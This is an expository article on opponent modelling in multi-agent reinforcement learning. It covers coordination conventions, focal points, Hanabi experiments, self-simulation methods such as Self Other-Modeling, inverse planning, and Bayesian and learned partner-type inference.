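# Opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning: self-simulation, symmetry breaking and the choice of conventions

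## Why other agents have to be predicted, and what a convention is

Opponent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with predicting another agent's actions, goals or learning. The agents are mostly programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training several such programs in a shared environment is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action, current goal or class of behaviour. The word "opponent" comes from chess and other competitive games, where much of the early work took place, but many researchers also use it for teammates.

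### A target that moves

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With two agents, the expected return J(π₁, π₂) depends on both policies. The best response to π₂ is the policy π₁ that maximizes the first agent's expected return when π₂ is held fixed.

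An agent's best response depends on the other agents' policies, so it may stop being the best when those policies change. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should always play paper. Once A learns to play scissors instead, B loses every round by playing paper, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. It undermines the convergence guarantees of ordinary reinforcement learning, which assume that the same action in the same state always has the same expected consequences.

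Single-agent learning methods run into trouble when the other agents are learning too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that these methods are enough if the other agents keep to fixed policies, even random ones. But they still need time to learn. An agent that meets a fully trained partner for the first time doesn't know the partner's policy, even though that policy is fixed.

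The standard formal description of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the full definition, which lists the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent and the observations each might receive. It also includes the probabilities of each starting state, of each next state after any combination of actions, and of what each agent observes. A single reward function gives every agent the same reward, and a horizon sets the number of steps. Each agent must act on its own history, without access to what the others have seen. The definition does not specify which policy the partner follows.

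### Why rivals are safer than teammates

Most agents learn by self-play, which means that their partners or opponents during training are copies of themselves or agents trained together with them. This works very well in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because policies from different equilibria can be paired without changing either player's average winnings. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are two equilibria of the same zero-sum game. The first player's average winnings have the same value, v, in both. Policy x guarantees the first player at least v against any opponent, and y′ holds any opponent to at most v. The first player therefore averages exactly v when x plays against y′, even if the two policies were never trained together.

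*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that in two-player zero-sum games, any equilibrium strategy has a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't matter which one an agent finds. An agent whose self-play has converged to an equilibrium therefore has that guarantee against unfamiliar opponents without modelling them.

Prediction can still help against an opponent who plays imperfectly. Treutlein and colleagues say that optimal policies are interchangeable "at least when considering optimal opponents". A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against everyone, including someone who only ever plays rock. A player who notices that the opponent always plays rock can win every round by playing paper. Albrecht and Stone trace early opponent modelling in chess-like games to the observation that the usual programs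 prepared for a foolproof opponent, while real players had limits that could be exploited. So in a zero-sum game, a good model of the opponent lets a player do better than the result they could guarantee without one.

Cooperative games offer no such guaranteed minimum. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a game in which two agents face ten identical levers. Each pulls one without seeing the other's choice. If both pull the same lever, the team receives 1, and otherwise it receives nothing. The paper then uses a variant in which one lever gives 0.9 instead of 1, which changes the solution. When the levers are identical, there are ten optimal joint policies, one per lever. Self-play settles on one of them and scores 1, the maximum.

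A second pair of agents, trained separately, also scores 1. The lever each pair settles on depends on accidents of training, such as the random numbers it started from, so we treat all ten levers as equally likely. In a test that researchers call cross-play, one agent from the first pair plays with one from the second. The chance that both learned lever 1 is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, and the same is true for each of the other nine levers, so the expected score is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1.

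More training would not help, because both agents already know the task. Better statistics about partners in general would not help either. With a partner drawn at random from the ten kinds, every lever earns 0.1 on average, so the best response to the whole population is no better than a guess. To do better, an agent needs to know something about its particular partner, or both agents need a reason to choose the same lever.

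The same problem arises on roads, where the stakes are higher. Hu and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles from several firms that meet every day in traffic situations nobody planned for. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that must avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. They could slow down instead, which requires no agreement about sides, but a robot trained by self-play has little reason to learn this because its training partner always swerves the matching way.

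### Conventions and focal points

Human drivers mostly manage to coordinate because they have a convention. The philosopher David Lewis starts from cases like this in *Convention* (1969). On a winding two-lane road, drivers care little which lane they use as long as the others do the same, so each chooses according to what they expect the others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's conventions as arbitrary, self-perpetuating solutions to recurring coordination problems. His full definition requires that everyone conforms to some regularity and expects everyone else to, and that they have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. They must also prefer that everyone conforms if nearly everyone does, and they would feel the same about some incompatible alternative if nearly everyone followed that instead. All this must be common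 knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, though critics have challenged virtually every clause of it. One objection, from Tyler Burge, is relevant to trained agents. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, even though none of them knows of an alternative. An agent trained by self-play is in much the same position, because it has only encountered one way of doing things. In reinforcement learning, "convention" therefore has a less demanding sense than Lewis's. It means one of several workable ways to coordinate, which succeeds only if the partner follows it too, and the agents don't have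 to know that it is a convention.

Conventions require a history, but people can sometimes coordinate without one by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to both parties because of its name, its position or their shared background. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails, so two people drawn from that group would match about three times in four, compared with one time in two if they had flipped coins. When told to meet a stranger in New York with no place or time arranged, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon.

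Schelling called the sample unscientific, and the respondents to the New York question probably lived near New Haven, which may explain why they chose the railway station. This dependence on who is asked is part of Schelling's account, in which prominence varies with time, place and what the parties know about each other. Being unique also makes an option more prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

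Schelling also saw why simple self-projection is not enough. A man who has lost his wife in a department store can't just ask what he would do in her place, because she is wondering the same about him, and her answer depends on his. They both need a clue that each expects the other to notice. There is no such clue if ten levers are described only by their payoffs, but there is one if the levers are physically in a row, because one is leftmost. An agent can use that clue only if its partner sees the same row and finds the same end obvious.

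### Hanabi, a game that runs on conventions

Much of the experimental work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

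On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A played card is added to its stack if it is the next one in order; otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. Discarding a card recovers one of the team's eight information tokens, and giving a hint uses one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand. The game ends if the team loses its third life. Under the published rules the team then scores zero, though some researchers count the cards already played.

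Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, because it starts with eight tokens and can recover at most seventeen by discarding and four by completing stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, even though one hint can cover several cards. Good teams therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose someone points out your one red card while the red stack is empty. You have learned only its colour, but you infer that they wouldn't have used a token on it unless you could play it. So you play it, and it turns out to be the red 1.

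Players can build on such inferences or agree on rules. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the example of a common rule, which is to discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Teammates then know which card a player will discard next, and can use a hint to save it if it matters.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 425 recorded two-player games between people and computed, for each of 9,017 plays, the chance of failure given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. This gap shows that partners' choices conveyed more than their literal content, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreed conventions, since a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap. The games came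 from a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

Trained agents also develop conventions, and different training runs produce different ones. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mean that its teammate could probably discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. When Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the same self-play method, they averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another.

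### Two ways for a prediction to fail

An agent that expects its partner to make the right move can be wrong because the partner is incompetent, or because it is competent but follows a different convention.

In the lever game, a partner that pulls at random scores 0.1 with anybody, including its own copy, and even an accurate model of it can't raise that score. A partner that always pulls lever 7 scores 1 with its copy and 0 with an agent committed to lever 3. If that agent has an accurate model of its partner, it can switch to lever 7 and raise the score from 0 to 1. In richer tasks, prediction also helps with weak partners, but the agent uses it differently, by relying on them less or doing their share of the work.

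Both failures occurred in the Hanabi experiments of Bard and colleagues. In one set of 50 independent two-player training runs, roughly a third got stuck below 15 points, even though the agents were playing with the partners they had trained with. Agents from the ten best runs scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply, in some cases to almost nothing, when the researchers paired them with each other. The fall was steeper because games that ended on the third lost life counted as zero. The researchers also tried pairing the learned agents with SmartBot, a strong hand-written program, but it crashed. SmartBot's inferences depend on all its teammates following its own rules, and the learned agents made moves that those rules exclude.

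We should therefore ask whether a method of opponent modelling assumes that the partner is competent, and whether it assumes that the partner has settled on the same convention. A low score on first meeting doesn't show which assumption was wrong. A high self-play score for the partner would rule out plain incompetence, but an agent seldom knows the self-play score of a partner it has just met.

Researchers study two versions of the first meeting, which differ in what the agent may assume about its partner. In zero-shot coordination, the partner comes from a separate training run but was also designed to coordinate with strangers, so the agent may presume competence and a common general approach, but no convention agreed beforehand. In ad hoc teamwork, the teammates' designers may never have considered strangers, so the agent can presume neither competence nor a shared convention. With ten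 equal levers and a single pull, the expected score is 0.1 in both versions. If the game repeats and the partner keeps pulling the same lever, an agent that sees the partner's first choice can score 1 on every later pull.

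## Assuming the other agent acts as oneself would

An agent's own policy is a complete model of how to act in the task, so the agent can predict a stranger by running that policy from the stranger's position. It can also infer the stranger's goal by finding which goal would have led it to make the same moves. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm called Self Other-Modeling (SOM), which uses the agent's own policy in both ways. Most recent methods instead train a dedicated network to represent the other agent, a contrast that *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) draws explicitly.

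### Simulation as a theory of mind-reading

The idea comes from philosophy. In 1986 Robert Gordon argued that people often explain and predict behaviour by putting themselves in the other person's place (summarised in Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, *Artificial Empathy*, 2026). To predict whether a colleague will take the early train, for example, someone imagines having the colleague's appointment and dislike of crowds, decides as they ordinarily would, and attributes the decision to the colleague instead of acting on it. Philosophers call this view simulation theory. Its main rival, the theory theory, holds that people apply general knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, much as they would apply a theory of how engines work.

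Gallese and Goldman (1998), in *Mirror neurons and the simulation theory of mind-reading*, connected the idea to certain cells in the monkey premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey performs an action, such as grasping an object, and when it watches another individual perform the same action. They suggested that such a matching system might be part of, or a precursor to, a general ability to read minds. The cells show only that the brain reuses some of its motor machinery, which does not establish that people work out each other's goals by simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* records a complaint that "simulation" has become a blanket term for many distinct approaches.

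Simulation appeals to a programmer whether or not people actually understand each other this way. The simulator needs the other person's beliefs and desires as inputs, but uses its own decision procedure. Its prediction can therefore be wrong because the inputs are wrong or because the other person decides differently. Self Other-Modeling (SOM) infers one input, the other agent's goal, and assumes that the other agent makes decisions the same way as the agent modelling it.

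### One network, run from both sides

In the games that Raileanu and colleagues study, both players see the whole board, but each knows only its own goal, such as the colour of coin it should collect. They can't exchange messages. Each agent has a neural network f with three inputs: the state of the board from its own viewpoint, its own goal and its current estimate of the other player's goal. The network returns a policy π and an estimate V of the return still to come:

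(π, V) = f(s_self, z_self, z̃_other; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To interpret the other player's moves, the agent runs the same network with the same weights from the other side:

f(s_other, z̃_other, z_self; θ)

The board is the same, but the two players' positions are swapped. The estimated goal now fills the slot for the acting player's goal, and the agent's real goal fills the slot for the other player's. The output gives the probability of each action if the agent were in the other player's position and pursuing the estimated goal.

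When the agent swaps roles with the other player in the second run, it assumes that the imagined player knows the agent's true goal, although the real player can't see that goal and may have guessed it wrongly. This assumption avoids the regress that troubled Schelling's separated couple, each wondering what the other expects. However, it also leads the agent to treat the other player as better informed than that player really is, especially in the opening moves.

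At the start of an episode, the estimate gives every goal equal weight. When the other player takes an action a, the agent computes the negative log-probability of that action:

L = −log π(a | s_other, z̃_other, z_self; θ)

The loss L is small if the estimated goal made the action likely. In ordinary training, the next step would be to adjust θ. SOM leaves θ alone and adjusts the goal estimate instead:

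z̃_other ← z̃_other − η ∂L/∂z̃_other

The step size η is 0.1, and in most experiments the agent takes ten such steps after each observed move. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights only at the end of the episode, using the agent's own reward.

A gradient step changes a quantity by a small amount, which is impossible if the quantity is a discrete goal such as "red". The Gumbel-Softmax method gets around this by replacing the hard choice with a soft one. The agent keeps a score ℓᵢ for each goal, adds random noise gᵢ drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and computes

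yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

At a low temperature τ, one of the yᵢ is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the result is almost a definite goal. It still varies smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through it. When the agent acts, it instead passes only the highest-scoring goal to its policy. The policy therefore chooses the same action whether the agent barely favours red or is nearly certain of it.

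### The same inference with exact probabilities

When there are only a few possible goals, Bayes' rule can do exactly what the gradient steps do roughly. Suppose that the other player is after red, green or blue coins, and that all three are equally likely at first. No coin is nearby, so the opening moves make no difference to how quickly anyone reaches one. During training, however, the agent has acquired the habit of opening differently for each colour:

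| Goal | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The other player moves left twice. If the moves are independent once the goal is fixed, then

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × π(left | goal) × π(left | goal)

The equal starting probabilities cancel out. The likelihood is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for red and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 each for green and blue. The probability of red is therefore 0.36/0.44, or about 0.82. A third move to the left would raise it to 0.93. This is a good inference from very little evidence if the partner has the same habits as the agent.

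Suppose the partner comes from another training run, in which left came to mean green and up came to mean red. This convention works just as well as the agent's own when both partners use it. The partner's goal is green, so it moves left twice. The agent makes the same calculation as before and again assigns a probability of 0.82 to red, and 0.09 to green, the true goal.

More observation makes the error worse. In the long run, this partner moves left three times as often as it moves up, and each move left beyond the number of moves up triples the agent's odds of red over green. The moves fit the hypothesis "red" exactly as well as a like-minded partner's moves would, so the agent predicts the next move correctly but gets the goal wrong. It could discover the mistake only from other evidence, such as the coins the partner eventually picks up or the reward at the end.

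### Coin, Recipe and Door

Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three small grid games and trained every model from five random seeds. They compared it with a model that received the other player's true goal, which gave an upper limit on what inference could achieve, and with three baselines that lacked this information. The simplest baseline had no model of the other player. Another had an extra output that learned to predict the other player's next action. The last used a separate network to predict those actions and passed that network's internal state to the policy.

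In the Coin game, two agents share an 8 × 8 grid with twelve coins, four in each of three colours. Each agent has a goal colour and ten moves. At the end, both receive the same reward, which is based on the coins they collected between them. It is the square of the number in the first agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the second agent's colour, minus the square of the number in the remaining colour. An agent that knows its partner's colour can help to collect it, but if it guesses wrongly, it may pick up the penalised colour instead.

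Suppose the agent has three blue coins, which is its own colour, and its partner has three green. The score is 9 + 9 = 18. There is time for one more coin, but no blue one is within reach. Picking up a green coin would raise the score to 9 + 16 = 25, and picking up a red one would lower it to 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. The agent with the swapped inference picks up the red coin, so it does slightly worse than an agent that makes no inference and leaves both coins alone.

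SOM earned more reward than all three baselines. Its agents collected mostly their own colour, but also clearly more coins in the partner's colour than in the penalised one. The baselines collected those two colours equally often. Even the baselines that learned to predict the partner's next action, with about 50% accuracy, did not learn from this to favour the partner's colour over the penalised one.

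This comparison doesn't show why SOM did better. Unlike the baselines, SOM estimates the goal explicitly and uses the agent's own policy to do so. A separately trained network that also estimated the goal explicitly would have shown how much each difference contributes, but the experiments didn't include one.

The Recipe game is competitive. Each agent must collect the three items in its recipe, such as two suns and a star, and the recipes overlap, with only enough items to complete one. The winner gets 1 point, and an agent loses 0.1 points for each item it collects but doesn't need. SOM won about 75–80% of its games against the baselines, which won about 15–20%. It lost by a wide margin to the model that knew its opponent's recipe.

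Raileanu and colleagues had first trained the models on a version without overlapping recipes, where all of them learned to complete about 90% of their recipes. SOM started the competitive game from one of these pretrained networks, one with no model of the opponent. So when it played against a baseline of that kind, it was predicting an opponent with the same architecture and early training, which is close to the ideal case for reasoning from oneself.

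In the Door game, the agents must take different roles. Five goals lie behind doors on one side of the grid, and each door stays open only while someone stands on its switch on the other side. Both agents receive 3 points when either reaches its own goal, and they lose 0.1 for every step. One agent must therefore give up its own goal, work out which goal its partner is heading for and stand on the matching switch.

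An agent that only walked to goals would have no basis for predicting one that stands on switches. Raileanu and colleagues therefore drew the two players for each episode from a pool of five and hid their identities, so that no agent could settle into one role and be recognised by it. The agents learned both roles, but SOM's lead over the baselines was smaller than in the other games. SOM also took longer to identify the goal, which left less time to use that information.

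Across the three games, SOM inferred the other player's goal in about 60–80% of episodes, counting only those in which the estimate became correct and stayed correct until the end. In Coin and Recipe, four fifths of these successes came within the first five steps. Going from one to five gradient steps per move improved performance in Coin by 6.9%, while going from ten to twenty improved it by less than 0.45%.

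None of these tests paired agents from separate training runs. The agents in Coin learned together, the partners in Door came from a single pool, and the rivals in Recipe kept learning against each other after the first 100,000 episodes. Training together gives agents many chances to develop the same habits, which the method needs. Raileanu and colleagues list play with new agents at test time as future work, along with partners who depart from the assumption that "the other player is just like the self". Their results show that self-projection works when agents are already similar, but they didn't test it with an agent from another training run, which could behave like the partner with the swapped opening moves.

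### A rational partner instead of a similar one

An agent can also infer goals without assuming that others share its habits. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) assumes that people tend to act rationally to achieve their goals, given the constraints of their surroundings. A planner works out which actions serve a goal, and the observer reverses this process to infer the goal from the actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum later called this approach inverse planning in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

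Real people don't always choose the best action, so the usual model allows for noise. Let Q_g(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible. The Boltzmann model makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The parameter β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they settle on the best action. Multiplying these probabilities over a sequence of moves, together with the prior probability of each goal, gives the posterior:

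P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version that infers beliefs along with goals. This matters because someone who walks away from the keys may not want them, or may think they are somewhere else.

This model can also produce the numbers in the table of opening moves. Suppose that left now leads directly to the red coins, up to the green and right to the blue, and that any other move is worse by one unit. With β = ln 3, or about 1.1, the best move has probability 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. Two moves to the left again make red 82% likely, but this time the inference depends on where the coins are, so it holds for a partner from any training run that heads more or less directly for its goal.

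The two methods give different results when there is no coin nearby. All three moves are then equally good for every goal, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one third and the observer learns nothing from the partner's move. The observer therefore doesn't misread a partner with swapped habits, but also misses what it could have learned from a partner who shares its own habits.

Inverse planning fails when a partner makes the same mistake every time. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the Boltzmann model, which the paper acknowledges covers only non-systematic deviations from the best course. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A for four days. If the observer knows that the goal is to reach the office, the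 model predicts route B on the fifth day just as confidently as it did on the first, because it treats each day's choice as independent and doesn't use past choices to predict future ones.

If the person's goal is unknown, the observer can mistake the habit for a preference. Suppose the observer's model gives route A a probability of 0.2 for someone who only wants to reach the office, and 0.6 for someone who also wants to stop at a bakery on the way. The observer starts out 95% sure that the person doesn't care about the bakery. Each morning the person takes route A triples the odds that they want to stop at the bakery. After four mornings the odds are 81 times higher and the probability is 0.81, even though the person may never have noticed the bakery.

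Laidlaw and Dragan address this by applying the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single trajectories, so that a policy π has probability proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is its expected return. In a simplified case, each person always takes the same one of three routes, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Seeing someone take route A one morning is then enough to predict that they will always take it. The full version also allows policies that mix routes, so its predictions adapt over several observations. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it predicted human players far better than ordinary Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. The method requires the person's reward function, and Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it may perform poorly with someone who plays very badly.

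Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model how an agent plans in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agent searches a short way ahead, acts and then plans again, so it can walk into a dead end and turn back. An observer using this model can recognise a failed attempt at a goal, whereas one using a standard model might take the wrong turn as evidence for a different goal. They report that their method infers goals more accurately than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Both remedies relax the assumption of competence by modelling how people fall short of it.

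### How much difference self-projection can tolerate

Work from 2025 and 2026 returns to predicting others from oneself and begins to address cases where the other agent is different. In *MetaMind* (2026), by Wang, Shelim and colleagues, each agent trains two inverse models on its own behaviour. One maps a sequence of actions to the goal behind it, and the other maps it to the belief. The agent has access to its own goals and beliefs, so it can check the models' outputs without outside labels. It then applies the same models to other agents' actions.

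Wang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this inference identifies the right goal from a known list. Let δ be the total mismatch between the other agent's actions and those that the observer's models predict for the true goal. Let γ be the margin, the smallest distance between the prediction errors for the true goal and those for any other goal on the list. The inference is correct whenever δ < γ/2, because the true goal's error is then at most δ, while every other goal's error is at least γ − δ, which is larger than δ.

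A partner with swapped habits fails this test. Its actions match the observer's predictions for a wrong goal, so the mismatch for the true goal is as large as the gap between the two goals. Under a second theorem by Wang and colleagues, a larger mismatch requires longer observation. But the mismatch, δ, is a total over all the steps observed. Longer observation helps if the partner differs only occasionally, but it may not if the partner differs at every step, because δ can then grow as fast as the margin.

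Wang and colleagues' experiments come closer than SOM's to testing how agents play with unfamiliar partners. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit, and replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a separately trained population. Across eight maps, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 62.7%, compared with 25.9% for MARIE, a system that trains its agents centrally. MetaMind could fine-tune its inverse models after a small amount of play, so these figures don't measure how well it plays with a new partner from the start. The two systems also differ in many other ways, so the result can't show how much of the gap comes from modelling other agents on oneself.

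Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, isolate the effect of similarity more cleanly, although they study language models rather than agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. They had pairs of models negotiate over five issues, each with a private table of how much every issue was worth. They then gave the finished transcripts to another model with its own table and asked it what one of the negotiators cared about most. The reader answered correctly 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, but only 51.6% of the time on the same transcripts when its table was inverted. The reader's own table should have made no difference, so the gap measures how far these models project their own preferences onto others.

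Kuhn and colleagues use the agent's own policy as a starting point that evidence can correct. Their system observes a grid without being told which moving object is an agent. It copies the networks of a previously trained agent, including the parts that predict the results of actions and assign values to situations. It then adjusts the copy to fit its observations, with a penalty for moving the weights away from the original. This lets it revise the values it started from, whereas SOM changes only the goal input within an episode.

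Kuhn and colleagues tested their system with a prior agent that had learned to collect food, a target agent that had learned to reach an edge of the grid, and a decoy that wandered at random. After 35 episodes, the system could imitate the target far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the target itself. The prior and target agents pursued different goals but shared an architecture, a grid and a set of moves. The researchers haven't tested how performance declines as the prior and the target become less alike.

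*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some similarity between agents. Its idealised agent predicts its own actions along with everything else in its world, so its own actions are evidence about what others will do. The agent's prior favours worlds with short descriptions, and a world of similar agents has a shorter description than one whose agents are all different, because one program covers much of their behaviour. Agents can be similar because they share an origin or arrived at the same solution to a task. Neither is guaranteed when two partners have just met, but the idealised agent can revise its expectation as it observes its partner.

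Agents can also project their values onto others without projecting their policies. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose have each agent learn to predict its own reward, then apply that prediction to what happens to others to estimate how good the outcome would have been for itself. Because the agent judges the others' situation and not their decisions, it doesn't assume that they chose well, but it does assume that they value the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false by making an apple worth twice as much to two of five agents in a game about keeping a river clean. The agents still cooperated, and the worst-off among them did better than in groups that could see each other's true rewards. But the groups that could see the difference in values didn't act on it either, so the test can't show whether projection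 would mislead agents that did act on it.

Another of their games shows that even perfect knowledge of others' rewards doesn't ensure that agents share a burden fairly. In Escape Room, five agents can earn 10 points each by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at the same moment, and each agent that pulls loses 1 point. Without any record of past episodes, the same agents pulled the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent keep a running record of who had done well. The agents shared the burden more fairly, but the team's return was about a fifth to a quarter below the best possible.

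The loss came from failures to coordinate. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35. If five agents choose independently, exactly three of them pull with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18, which matches the rate Mohamed and colleagues observed. Giving all the agents the same accurate account barely helped, because they knew who had paid in the past but had no way to agree on who should pay this time. Agents can therefore face the lever problem even when they understand each other's interests well.

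### Competence and convention

Self Other-Modeling (SOM) assumes that the partner plays as well as the agent does, and in the same way. A partner that moves at random breaks this assumption and raises the agent's prediction loss. With the probabilities in the table of opening moves, the average loss per move is about 0.95 when the partner plays as the agent would and the agent has identified its goal. For a random partner, it is about 1.24, whichever goal the agent tries. An agent could treat a persistently high loss as a warning and rely less on its estimate of the partner's goal, although SOM has no such step.

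Self-simulation also assumes that the partner has settled on the same convention. When the partner's habits are exactly swapped, the average loss is 0.95, the same as with a partner that shares the agent's convention, so the loss doesn't reveal that the agent is working towards the wrong goal. Other differences in convention would usually affect the loss, but the agent would still look for the best explanation of its partner's actions among its own habits.

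Inverse planning assumes that the partner is roughly competent, and β sets the assumed degree of competence. Whether it also assumes a shared convention depends on the task. If the value of an action depends only on where the coins are, the planner can calculate it without knowing the players' conventions. In Hanabi, the value of a hint depends on what the receiver will do with it, so the planner needs a policy for the receiver before it can infer the hint's purpose. If it uses its own policy, it assumes a shared convention.

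## Learning from many kinds of partner

An agent that has trained with many partners can model a new one on them instead of on itself. Some of them may have played poorly or had habits very different from its own. The agent can use this experience during play to work out what kind of partner it has. Its designers can also choose the training partners so that one policy does reasonably well with almost anyone. These approaches often go together, because a policy with memory can learn to recognise partners without a separate model of them.

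### Recognising a partner from a list

In ad hoc teamwork, a simple way to recognise a partner is to start from a list of known types. Each type θ is a complete policy π_θ, which may be skilled or unskilled and may follow any convention. The agent starts with a prior probability for each type and updates it after every action it observes:

P(θ | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(θ) × π_θ(a₁ | h₁) × … × π_θ(a_t | h_t)

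Here h_t is the history before action a_t. This is Bayes' rule again, but the hypotheses are now whole policies instead of goals. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected value,

Σ_θ P(θ | h) Q_θ(h, a)

where Q_θ(h, a) is the return from taking action a and then playing as well as possible with a partner of type θ.

Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped kitchen and block each other unless they both walk the same way round. One cook is an agent that knows two types of partner. One type walks clockwise on 90% of trips, and the other walks anticlockwise on 90%. If the agent starts out thinking both types are equally likely, seeing its partner make one clockwise trip raises its estimate for the clockwise type to 90%, and a second raises it to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

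A partner of neither type might choose a direction at random on each trip. After any odd number of trips, it will have gone one way more often than the other, so the agent will give one of its two types a probability of at least 90%. This happens because the posterior only compares the types on the list with each other. As with self-simulation, a persistently high prediction loss would reveal the poor fit. The average loss per trip is about 0.33 for a partner whose type is on the list and 1.20 for the random one.

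### Letting a network find the types

Writing out a list of policies is impractical in most games. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to find useful types itself. One part of the network receives the state of the game, and another receives statistics about the opponent's past behaviour. In the more elaborate of their two designs, several "experts" each estimate the value of every action, and the network combines their estimates:

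Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and depend only on the opponent's statistics. They play the same role as the posterior over types, but nobody has to specify the types. Training adjusts the experts and the weights together to predict the agent's reward.

He and colleagues tested the design in a football game on a small grid, against a hand-written program that chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. An agent trained only against the defending version averaged −0.27 points against the attacking version, while a specialist averaged 0.90. An ordinary network trained against both, with no opponent statistics, averaged 0.81 against attackers and 0.50 against defenders. The network with experts averaged 0.87 against attackers, closing most of the gap with the specialist, and 0.49 against defenders, only 0.01 below the ordinary network.

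They also used quiz bowl, in which players can interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. The opponents were recordings of real players, and the network received the number of questions each had answered, how early they usually buzzed in and how often they were wrong. It averaged 1.29 points, compared with 0.95 for a network without these statistics. Against players who waited until the last quarter of the question, the network learned that it could safely wait too, and the difference was largest, with scores of 0.56 and −1.01.

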